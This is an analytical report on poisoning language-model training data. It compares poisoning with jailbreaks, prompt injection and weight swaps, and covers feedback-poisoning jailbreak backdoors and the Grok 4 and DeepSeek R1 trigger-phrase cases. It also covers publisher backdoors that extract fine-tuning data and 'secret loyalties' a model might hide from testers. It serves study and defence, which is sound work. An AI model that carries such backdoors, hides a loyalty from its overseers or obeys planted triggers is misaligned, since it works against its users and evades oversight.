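# Attacker goals that only training-data poisoning can achieve

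## Ways to attack a language model and the access each needs

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, a process that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program continues text well. The model's behavior comes from this data rather than from rules the developer wrote, so someone who changes the data can change the behavior. Training-data poisoning means planting or altering material that a model will train on to change how the model behaves.

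Poisoning is one of several ways to make a model misbehave, and usually not the easiest. A user can persuade a chatbot to break its rules, a stranger can hide instructions in a web page the chatbot will read, and an employee can change its settings. Whether an attacker needs to poison the training data depends on who they are and what they want. Following a model from its first training run to a live conversation shows who can access it at each stage.

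### From the training data to the conversation

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text, most of it gathered from the public web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a study of planted behavior in AI systems that act through tools, says that the later stages are closed to ordinary web users, but an outsider can put content on the web and hope a developer collects it for pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, call this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't control whether the material gets past the developer's filters, ends up in the training set, or has the intended effect.

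Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example answers, people's comparisons between answers, and rewards. These datasets are small and mostly private, so the attacker generally needs to be an employee or a supplier. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Banerjee and Aarne add that some developers also train on users' ratings of answers, which would give ordinary users a small influence on post-training.

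Poison at either stage can produce a backdoor, meaning behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. The trigger can be a word, phrase or situation, and the model acts normally without it.

Once training ends, the model is a file of weights, which an attacker with access to the servers could replace. In a blog post that preceded the report, Banerjee notes that such a swap gets around every defense aimed at the training data. Some developers instead release the file to the public as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. An attacker can then publish an altered copy and wait for others to build on it, without breaking into a server.

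The company that runs a product on top of the model, often the developer itself, then writes a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The user's messages come after it. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

The model may also read web pages, files or emails during the conversation, so an attacker can reach it without taking part. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in this material and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes this to a design flaw. Language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so text that should only inform the model can also direct it. Retrieval poisoning is simpler and leaves the model itself unchanged. The attacker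 plants pages that a model will find by search and repeat, as with the Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda sites that chatbots sometimes cite.

| Route | Who can use it | Whom it affects | How long it lasts | Must the attacker act again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | Anyone who can publish on the web | All users of the finished model, or those who meet the trigger | Until the developer retrains or retires the model | Only if the attacker has to supply a trigger |
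| Poisoned post-training data | Data contractor, employee, perhaps users who rate answers | The same | The same | The same |
| Swapped weights | Employee or intruder with access to the servers | Everyone whom that copy serves | Until someone checks the file and restores it | Only if the attacker has to supply a trigger |
| Altered open-weight model | Whoever publishes the copy | Everyone who downloads it or uses a product built on it | As long as people keep that copy | Only if the attacker has to supply a trigger |
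| Edited system prompt | Employee of the company that runs the product | All users of the product | Until someone notices and reverses the edit | No |
| Jailbreak | Any user | That user's own conversation | One conversation | Yes, every time |
| Prompt injection | Anyone who can put text where the model will read it | Users whose model reads that text | While the text stays in place and still works | No, but the model has to come across it |
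| Retrieval poisoning | Author of web pages | Users whose questions lead the model to those pages | While search keeps finding them | No, but the pages have to stay findable |

The last column matters because a backdoor that the attacker has to trigger by typing something personally gives roughly what a good jailbreak gives, after much more work. But if an ordinary situation is the trigger, the behavior will still appear even if the attacker lost interest years ago.

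### When a goal needs poisoning

Existing catalogues of attacks don't show which harms need which route, and aren't meant to. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's aim and lists several more than once, because one technique can serve different aims. It lists both backdoors and jailbreaks under misuse, which means getting forbidden output. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a survey by the Japanese government's AI safety institute (AISI Japan), sorts twelve types of attack by where they enter, and six of them can cause what it calls a model malfunction. So an experiment in which poisoned data caused some harm is not by itself a reason to think the harm requires poisoned data.

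A goal needs poisoning, for a given attacker, if that attacker has no substitute route. A substitute route is another attack available to the same attacker that has the same effect on the same people for as long.

This test depends mostly on whether the attacker needs one answer or the same behavior in every deployed copy of the model. Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot needs only one good answer, even if the model refuses the next person who asks. An attacker who wants a coding assistant to write weak code for thousands of companies needs every deployed copy to do it in conversations the attacker never sees, which no number of successful jailbreaks can achieve.

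Whether a goal requires poisoning also depends on the attacker's access. For example, an attacker may want a chatbot to promote one political position to all its users. An outsider who can only publish web pages can plant pages for the chatbot to find, but these affect only users whose questions lead it to search the web. To reach the rest, the outsider has to poison the training data. An employee may be able to reach everyone by editing the system prompt.

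In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to users. xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). Bloomberg Law (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* that the change bypassed xAI's review process for prompt edits. By the company's account, the employee altered Grok's behavior by editing its prompt, without training the model.

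xAI said the system prompt was edited early on May 14, according to The Decoder (2025), and had reversed the edit by the time it explained the incident late on May 15. The company had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident that February. An employee who wanted conspicuous changes for two days could edit the system prompt instead of poisoning the training data, but this wouldn't work for an employee who wanted a subtle slant lasting a year, who would have to consider changing the weights or the post-training data. A company can use a simple check to detect swapped weights, comparing the file it is running with a recorded fingerprint of the file it trained. Banerjee recommends doing this regularly, but says he wouldn't be surprised if developers in a hurry skip checks of this sort.

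### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne define "integrity" as a system's freedom from secret or unauthorized modification, and they divide attacks on it into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or wasteful of computing power. Subversion makes the model advance the attacker's interests, and includes systematic political bias, basic backdoors, and secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a trained, undisclosed disposition to serve the interests of a particular person or body, called the principal.

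These attacks differ in how easily a developer could detect them. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests, although Banerjee allows that an attack might hurt a model's real work without lowering its test scores. Political bias is also easy to find because it appears in answer after answer, although it is harder to agree on what counts as neutral. A backdoor can go undetected through any number of tests that don't include its trigger. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties in the long run, since a capable enough model might hide its loyalty from the people testing it.

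Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that the same attack on the training data may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending on the model's ability. Data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one the disposition to plan on the attacker's behalf. If that's right, poisoning experiments on small models could understate what the same data would do to later, stronger models. This is a conjecture, and Banerjee and Aarne think it unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could instill anything so precise. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee similarly writes that an outside attacker needs no access to the company but sees little of what happens to the data, and could probably manage only basic backdoors.

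The scheme classifies attacks by their result, whatever the method. An attacker could sabotage or subvert a model through its data or by replacing its weights. The scheme excludes jailbreaks because the user modifies nothing. NIST uses "integrity" more broadly, for any attack that makes a system work against its intended objectives, so its definition includes prompt injection. Nearly all the attacks in the scheme aim to affect every copy of a model. It is therefore reasonable to suspect poisoning in cases of sabotage and subversion, and necessary to check that suspicion separately for outsiders and for staff.

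### Whether outsiders can reach the training data

These attacks matter in practice only if an outsider can realistically get data into a training set. For a long time, researchers mostly assumed this was possible and studied what an attacker who controlled some share of the data could do. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, investigated whether an attacker could gain that control.

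"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten public image datasets, most of which pair each image with a caption. Such datasets usually store links to images rather than copies, so what a later user downloads can differ from what the curators saw. The researchers calculated that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets, for $60. In a local test on LAION-400M, a much smaller share, 1,000 images or 0.00025% of the dataset, was enough to make a model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. People were still downloading these old datasets, and over six months the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they did not poison any.

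For text, Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, which developers use as periodic snapshots. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was taken. The researchers estimated that, without defenses, an outsider could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. They said that blocks and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

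After learning of this problem, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began to supply digital fingerprints of the images, so that a downloader can discard any that have changed. This also discards images with harmless changes. When the researchers compared an old copy of one dataset with a fresh download, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched exactly. Most of the others had presumably just been re-encoded or resized. The researchers had no comparable fix for a general crawl of the web, where nobody holds a trusted original to compare with.

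The main objection came two years later, when *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing et al., 2025) reviewed the published attacks and found that they assume the attacker has partial or even full access to the data, usually without enough justification. Developers keep their datasets private and clean them heavily. Meta, for instance, filtered web text for safety and then for quality before training its Llama models on it. Even if some poison gets through, the attacker doesn't know what the developer will do next. A model that learns a harmful behavior at one stage may lose it at the next, when the developer trains it on different data toward a different objective.

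I̶t is worth separating the two halves of this, because they have fared differently.

The newest evidence on access somewhat favors the attacker. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack through public comment sections. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the simulation, 72% of the planted comments remained after the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of an openly published data pipeline. Multiplied together, these rates give a planted comment about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data.

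Any one comment has only a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, but an attacker can make up for this by using a program to post many of them. If a backdoor takes a few hundred documents, as experiments suggest, Graf and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need to post on between 100,000 and a million pages. They also examined online advertisements and found them useless for poisoning, because the ads' content never reaches the crawled text. These results come from a single pipeline, and the team posted nothing on real sites, where protections against bots might have blocked many of the comments.

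The same study mostly supports He and colleagues on the later stages. The team trained small models on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pretraining, heavy poisoning had raised the preference for the favored company by 19 percentage points in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights. After ordinary post-training with clean data, 2.6 points remained. The smallest model kept 7.4 points. These models are tiny by current standards and the behavior was a mild preference, so planted behaviors may not all fade like this. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites two earlier studies in which behavior planted in pretraining survived later training.

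Researchers also disagree about how strictly developers vet post-training data. He et al. describe it as carefully supervised and cleaned. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet it less strictly than web text, because developers expect attacks from the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. Neither side has figures from inside a company. The AI developer Anthropic, writing about a joint study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, took a position close to the objectors' on one point. It said attackers are mainly limited by the difficulty of getting their chosen material into a training set, and then of making its effects last through post-training.

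### Known cases

In published accounts, no developer has confirmed that someone deliberately poisoned the training data of a language model it had deployed. Several reports are similar enough that people cite them as if they were confirmed cases.

The best-known case concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that a certain prompt made R1 drop its restrictions while it had no internet connection. Pliny, a well-known author of jailbreaks, had posted a collection of them, covering more than 25 models, in a public code repository. The two concluded that R1 must have trained on that collection. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the model's behavior, without a statement from DeepSeek or an examination of the training data. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that anyone planted the collection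 for R1 to learn from, since people can use publicly posted jailbreaks themselves.

Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless present the R1 case as a successful backdoor attack by one person. This is hard to reconcile with what Banerjee wrote earlier about a similar episode. He said that Grok 4 had picked up a working backdoor by training on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks, that this was not an intentional attack, and that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories. The earlier explanation fits the evidence better. If it is right, public text can leave a backdoor in a deployed model by accident, which is some support for the idea that someone could do it on purpose.

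Other reports are even less precise. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a covert trade in feeding false data and backdoors to large models. It doesn't establish that anyone altered a training set rather than planted pages for chatbots to find. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, cites malware found in a popular model repository as evidence that the threat is no longer theoretical. That malware attacks whoever downloads the files and isn't evidence of what a model learned. In the same guide, Vectra AI reports that none of the surveys it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning occurs.

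Carlini and colleagues, who are among the few to have looked for signs of poisoning, searched two of the image datasets they studied for links that led to different pictures after the site changed owners. They found one such site, which belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

It is unclear how reassuring the lack of recorded attacks should be. A working backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Banerjee says the most successful sabotage operations between states are the ones nobody hears about, because the victims would rather not publicize them and the attackers have no reason to.

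## Harmful instructions on request and a planted jailbreak phrase

Some attackers want a chatbot to answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse, such as how to make a drug or a weapon. Jailbreak prompts can do this, but they may soon stop working. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) investigates whether an attacker could poison training data to plant a more dependable secret phrase that makes the model answer any question it would otherwise refuse, while it still behaves safely for everyone else.

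### Poisoning the feedback

Rando and Tramèr targeted the part of post-training that uses people's preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has two steps. In the first, annotators write prompts, read two answers from a model, and mark the better one, which in safety training means the less harmful one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. If r(p, x) is the score for answer x to prompt p, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

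−log σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected))

Here σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's, so the reward model comes to score answers roughly as the annotators would. In the second step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

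The attacker in this study is a dishonest annotator, who marks the harmful answer as better whenever the secret phrase is in the prompt. If the attack works, the reward model reverses its scoring when the phrase appears, and the second step then teaches the assistant to comply. The annotator's influence is indirect, because annotators don't write the assistant's answers or score them in the second step.

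To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr altered Anthropic's public set of about 42,500 safety comparisons. They used it to train versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before poisoning, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, lowered this to about 42% when the phrase was present. Without the phrase it stayed at about 74%, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

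The assistant itself was much harder to corrupt. At both model sizes, the phrase made it give harmful answers across topics only once 5% of the data, about 2,100 comparisons, was poisoned. An attack on a single harmful topic worked at 3% but had little effect on other topics. Rando and Tramèr called the rates needed "likely impractical". They suggested that this kind of training tolerates bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

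Even the 5% figure assumes that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts in both steps. The harm was also modest. Rando and Tramèr measured it with a clean reward model's scores, and several of the sample answers they print are only a few words agreeing to something cruel. The phrase clearly removed refusals, but this doesn't show that it could get competent instructions out of a small model from 2023.

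Later researchers needed less poison, under different training methods. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used the same data with direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on the annotators' choices without a separate reward model. Poisoning the most influential 0.5% of the data made a Llama 2 model's answers about as harmful as poisoning 4% at random, with an average of 3.4 on a five-point scale of harm in both cases. But selecting those examples required full access to a trained copy of the model, which an annotator working on a closed model wouldn't have. The best examples for Llama 2 were also almost entirely different from the best ones for two other models.

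Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, attacked a newer kind of training, in which the model earns rewards for solving math, science and programming problems that a program can check. They added 200 poisoned problems to training sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the share of triggered requests that got a harmful answer rose from between 9% and 25% to between 60% and 76%. Their trigger was a longer set of instructions, so it is less convenient than a secret phrase. (Other researchers have tried planting a jailbreak in pretraining, as one of four goals in an experiment that the section on making a model fail for everyone describes.)

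These results weaken the objection that the attack takes too much data. They don't show that an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set, because the experimenters put it there themselves.

### Cheaper ways to get a harmful answer

Someone who wants one harmful answer has little reason to plant a jailbreak phrase in training data. They would have to find work as an annotator or supply data in some other way, wait for the developer to train and release a model, and hope that the phrase still worked. They could instead try an ordinary jailbreak the same afternoon and lose only a few minutes if it failed.

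How good a substitute this is depends on how hard current models are to jailbreak. Much of the recent public evidence concerns xAI's Grok. Researchers jailbroke Grok 4 within 48 hours of its release in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025). SC Media reports that the researchers, from the security firm NeuralTrust, had success rates of 67% for firebomb instructions, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. Another tester found that the model complied with harmful requests without any jailbreak (*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*).

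A year later, people were still getting past Grok's safeguards, though not on every try. The security firm Mindgard demonstrated a jailbreak that produced prohibited images, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios reporters tried the same prompt (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually work. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reported in August 2026 that a subscription chatbot service marketed to criminals was selling jailbroken access to Grok on the open web, at five price levels.

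Grok is not representative of the best-defended models. Some developers now use a separate filter to detect jailbreaks. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems, in use at Anthropic and elsewhere, that retrain such filters on variants of each new jailbreak. A jailbreak against such a model may be hard to find and may stop working soon after it is found.

An attacker who can't get past these filters can use an open-weight model instead. The user controls the whole system, so there is no outside filter, and the model's refusals are easy to remove. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), researchers writing for the AI safety organization FAR.AI removed the safeguards from DeepSeek's R1 without lowering the quality of its answers. Users can also skip this step, since one company rents out an open-weight model with its refusals already removed. It advertises the model to security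 testers and researchers on a page titled *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*.

Some closed models have had a similar weakness because their developers let customers fine-tune them, that is, train a private copy further on the customer's own examples. *Illusory Safety* found that this could remove the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. In a July 2025 summary of later work, Brendan Murphy and his co-authors reported that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fully complied with requests about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. They advised companies to treat releasing any model that customers can fine-tune as releasing its "evil twin". Fine-tuning does use harmful training data, but the attacker changes only their own copy and doesn't have to hide anything from the developer.

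So an attacker who wants one harmful answer doesn't need to poison training data. The exception would be an answer that only a well-defended closed model could give, because no open-weight model is capable enough and the developer doesn't allow fine-tuning.

### What a planted phrase would add

A person who wants hundreds of answers that a model would normally refuse to give, however, may have to keep finding new jailbreaks over many months, because each one may fail on the next topic or stop working after the developer's next fix. A planted phrase would work on any request, and fixes aimed at other jailbreaks might not affect it. It would also become more valuable as ordinary jailbreaks became harder to find, which developers are working toward.

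Some evidence suggests that a planted phrase is stronger than anything an attacker could find by searching. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest in which teams received five Llama 2 models, each with a different planted phrase, and had to find text that made the answers as harmful as possible. Twelve teams made valid submissions, and on four of the five models, none found anything that worked better than the planted phrase.

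But the same contest suggests that the phrase may not stay secret. One contestant recovered one phrase exactly and another except for its last character. The organizers had made this easier than it would be in practice by poisoning 25% of the data and providing five closely related models for comparison. A developer normally has no such set of models, but it does have the training data, which contains the phrase in this kind of attack. Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehavior, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. He adds that this would be expensive and works only if nobody has tampered with the stored data.

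The attacker also reveals the phrase by using it. On a closed model, every use sends the phrase to the developer's servers along with a harmful request. Once someone notices, the developer can immediately block any prompt containing the phrase, then retrain the model to refuse such prompts. Banerjee points to experiments in which backdoors survived standard safety training, but in that training the developer doesn't know the trigger. A developer who knows it can remove the backdoor much more easily by training on exactly the prompts that cause the problem.

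This weakens the claim that a planted phrase lasts. If the phrase stops working, the poisoner has to wait for another training run to plant a new one, whereas a jailbreaker can try a variation of a failed prompt right away. The phrase also lasts only while it stays secret, so sharing or selling it would probably make it useless.

Separate filters also limit what the planted phrase can do, because stopping the assistant from refusing doesn't switch off another program that inspects the conversation. As developers rely more on filters and less on the assistant's own refusals, jailbreaks get harder, but the planted phrase also becomes less useful. And since anyone can run an open-weight model without refusals, the phrase helps an attacker only to the extent that the closed model is more capable than the best open one.

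Poisoning can still be useful to a patient attacker who rarely uses the phrase and keeps it secret, if the target is a closed model that is well ahead of open ones and very hard for outsiders to jailbreak. This attacker is more like a government or company insider who wants an unrestricted model for themselves than an ordinary user who wants harmful instructions. The section on secretly loyal models discusses such insiders.

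### Grok 4 and a jailbreaker's name

This kind of backdoor seems to have arisen by accident in Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Users could reportedly weaken the model's refusals with a prompt containing little more than the name of Pliny, the jailbreaker from the DeepSeek case. Banerjee traces this to X posts in the training data and doesn't think anyone intended an attack.

The first part of this is plausible, because xAI trains Grok on posts from X, as Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* notes. But Banerjee states the cause without reporting a test of it, and xAI does not appear to have commented on it.

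Grok 4 could also search the web and X during a conversation, so it might have looked Pliny up and followed what it found. That would be prompt injection, which doesn't change the model. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a review from the same month, describes a similar phrase that Pliny published for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model at once. One user asked about the 77 websites the model had looked at first. The reviewer presumed that the phrase worked because the model searched for the phrase's meaning and found Pliny's site. Another user soon reported that the phrase no longer worked.

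Search had certainly misled Grok 4 in other ways that month. According to Willison (2025), in *15th July 2025*, xAI said the model had picked up bad material from the web when users asked about its identity. xAI fixed this by changing the system prompt to tell the model not to trust outside sources about itself.

Some observers had already mistaken a search result for poisoned training data once, when Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene lyrics. Pliny said in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* that the model's search tool had fetched text he had put on the internet months earlier.

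It is also unclear how much Pliny's name affected Grok 4's behavior, because a tester had found that the model complied with harmful requests without a jailbreak. Settling this would require a comparison like the one in *BadEngram* (2026), which planted a phrase in a model's built-in memory component rather than through feedback data. *BadEngram* tested the original and altered models with and without the phrase. The original model gave harmful answers to 1.7% of requests without the phrase and 3.5% with it, while the altered model did so for 0.9% without it and 47.8% with it. This is strong evidence that the alteration caused the behavior.

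Banerjee offers no comparable test for Grok 4, and such a test would also have to be run with search turned off. His explanation is plausible but unproven. The DeepSeek report is better on this one point because R1 was offline at the time.

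## Stealing private data added in later training

Companies often download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on their own records, such as customer questions. A model memorizes some of what it trains on, so someone who can talk to the finished chatbot may be able to extract some of those records. A jailbreak can get forbidden instructions out of a model, but it wouldn't be enough here, because even a model that refuses nothing can't recite most of its training data on request. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much more an attacker could extract by planting a behavior in the model before the company downloads it.

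### The publisher's backdoor

The attacker in this study is the model's publisher, who trains a backdoor into the model before releasing it. The trigger makes the model repeat questions from its training data. A company then downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private question-and-answer pairs, and puts the result online as a chatbot. The publisher opens the public chatbot, types the trigger, and collects the questions it outputs. The publisher has not seen the company's data before this point, but the backdoor makes the model repeat training questions in general, including those the company added.

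The publisher needs complete control of the model before release, but no access to the company's computers or its training data. To extract the data, the publisher needs only the text of the chatbot's answers. The attack also requires that the company choose this model, train it on something worth stealing, and let outsiders use it. The publisher has to know which products come from the tampered model, but companies often disclose this, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a second planted response can identify those products.

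They tested two Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with between 3 and 32 billion weights. Acting as the company, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from one of two public datasets, one with general requests and one that also included questions about finance. At best, the publisher recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word, or 94.9% when the researchers assumed that it already knew how the questions began. The backdoor changed the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by at most about one percentage point, so a company comparing models would have had no reason to avoid the tampered one.

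The attack recovered only the questions, but the publisher can ask the chatbot each stolen question and get an answer similar to the one in the training data. The questions may also be the sensitive part, for example if patients described their symptoms in them.

However, the publisher has to query the chatbot many times. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 answers for each prompt they kept from a list of 50 to 300. A company could slow this down by limiting how much each account can ask. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) re-ran the attack with about 100 answers per prompt and three passes through the private data during fine-tuning instead of five. They recovered between 0.2% and 5.7% of the questions nearly word for word. In half of their twelve combinations of model and dataset, they recovered less than they did from a model with no backdoor. They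 were using the attack as a baseline for one of their own, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did. Still, the 76.3% figure looks more like a result from favorable conditions than a typical one.

### What an untouched model gives away

In ordinary extraction, nobody has tampered with the model, and the attacker recovers whatever it happened to memorize. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this kind of memorization in OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of a set of Wikipedia passages in its training data, and it produced exactly the next 50 for 0.74% of the passages. The rate was 0.04% for passages from entries dated after the training data ends, so nearly all of the exact matches on the training passages came from memorization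 rather than guessing.

Some texts are much easier to extract. Cooper and colleagues calculated that 100,000 tries per passage would extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word from Llama 3.1 70B. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a law paper, cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences they train on, and notes that repetition in the training data makes memorization more likely. A company's private records probably aren't repeated across the web the way passages from a bestseller are.

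These measurements also assume that the attacker already has the text just before the part to be extracted, which someone seeking private records usually doesn't have. In a closer comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights without a backdoor and simply asked it for its training questions. It produced between 5% and 9% of them, depending on the test, while the backdoored version produced about 40%. The backdoor therefore increased the yield at least fourfold in this experiment.

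Some of this increase may come from accidental matches. Cooper and colleagues found that when they asked for only 10 tokens, the model's success rate on text it had never seen was about a quarter of its rate on training text. The questions in the finance dataset average 12 tokens by Furukawa and Oprea's count. A backdoor that makes a model produce thousands of typical-looking questions will also produce more accidental matches. Using the trigger on a backdoored model that never trained on the private data would show how many matches are accidental.

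Counting only exact matches can also understate a leak. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got open models that had not been tampered with to produce examples from their post-training data. Close matches in wording seemed negligibly rare, but matches in meaning were, by a conservative estimate, ten times as common. A competitor could use these to train a similar model, though they wouldn't help a thief who wants a card number. This method requires control over the hidden formatting that separates a user's message from the model's reply, which closed products don't normally allow, whereas the backdoor works through an ordinary chat window.

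### Defenses

A company could check a downloaded model for the backdoor by asking it to recite its training data and seeing whether it does so suspiciously well. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked when the company's request resembled the trigger, but not when the trigger was unlike anything a company would think to try.

More fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor either. Each pass through the private data makes the model memorize more of it, and the overlap between the model's output and the real questions generally grew over ten passes. By contrast, later training mostly erased the planted brand preferences in the study of poisoned web comments.

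Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the model, partly by adding random noise. It stopped the extraction, but accuracy on a test of math problems fell from 14% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, depending on the strength of the protection.

An appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper describes an easy defense that worked, although they conclude that none of the defenses they investigated is satisfactory. Fine-tuning can teach a model to predict both the questions and the answers, or only the answers. When they trained a backdoored model to predict only the answers, the average overlap with real questions fell from about 30% to 5%, lower than for a model with no backdoor that was trained to predict both. Furukawa and Oprea found that the same change sharply reduced word-for-word leaks in their own attack, though poisoning still somewhat increased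 the number of matches in meaning.

Many companies may already train models only on the answers without knowing that this protects them. The experiments used a popular training tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and at the time the tool trained on the questions too by default. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for a later version says that the default for data stored as pairs of prompts and completions is to train only on the answers. Training this way doesn't protect private information in the answers, which the model still has to learn.

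### Other ways to get the same data

Prompt injection is a poor substitute for the backdoor. It can make a model reveal what is in a live conversation, including files and emails the model has opened, but not what the model absorbed in training and can't readily recall. Hidden instructions would add little anyway, since the publisher can already type whatever they like to the chatbot. Prompt injection becomes useful if the company keeps its records in a database that the chatbot searches, instead of training on them. In that case the attacker doesn't need a backdoor. (A backdoor can also make a model repeat the contents of a live conversation, which the section on making a model fail for everyone covers.)

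An employee of the company could copy the records. A publisher could try to steal them from outside by hiding malware in the download, as attackers have done before. The malware could collect the whole dataset, answers included, but the company can scan for malicious code or open the file on a computer with no internet connection. A backdoor consists only of altered weights and sends nothing out until someone queries the model. So a backdoor may be the only way for a publisher who can't get into the company's systems to obtain more than a small part of the data.

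The publisher controls the whole model, so this doesn't show that the goal requires poisoned training data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model poisoning, where the attacker can interfere with the training process itself, from data poisoning, where the attacker can only add examples to what someone else trains on. Zhang and colleagues' publisher runs the training and so has far more power than someone who plants web pages. The company's own dataset stays clean, and this is poisoning only in a broad sense. A company can reduce the risk by downloading models directly from developers it trusts, but that wouldn't help if an outsider had poisoned a trusted developer's data.

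Earlier attacks of this kind also tampered with the published model. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a model's weights so that they could later reconstruct individual examples from its fine-tuning data. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, tampered with a model to make it easier to tell whether a particular record was in its fine-tuning data. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), older privacy attacks relied on the attacker being able to write directly into the victim's fine-tuning dataset, which outsiders can rarely do.

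### Attackers who control only data

Some companies let outsiders contribute training data, for instance by training on conversations with their users. Furukawa and Oprea studied an attacker who has only this access and doesn't know which model the company started from. They added 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 ordinary mathematics and programming problems. The share of other people's questions that the attacker could recover nearly word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% in one Qwen model and from 1.9% to 5.9% in a Llama model. On a set with 100 poisoned examples, the best filter they tried caught 39% of them.

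This is real data poisoning, and it worked at least three times as well as ordinary extraction in those two cases. But the attacker's examples came from the same dataset as the ones to be stolen, which would be hard for an outsider to arrange. In a more restricted test, the attacker could only chat with the company's bot, and the bot had to write the problems and answers. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate for the same Qwen model was 3.5%, compared with 8.4% when the attacker could submit examples directly.

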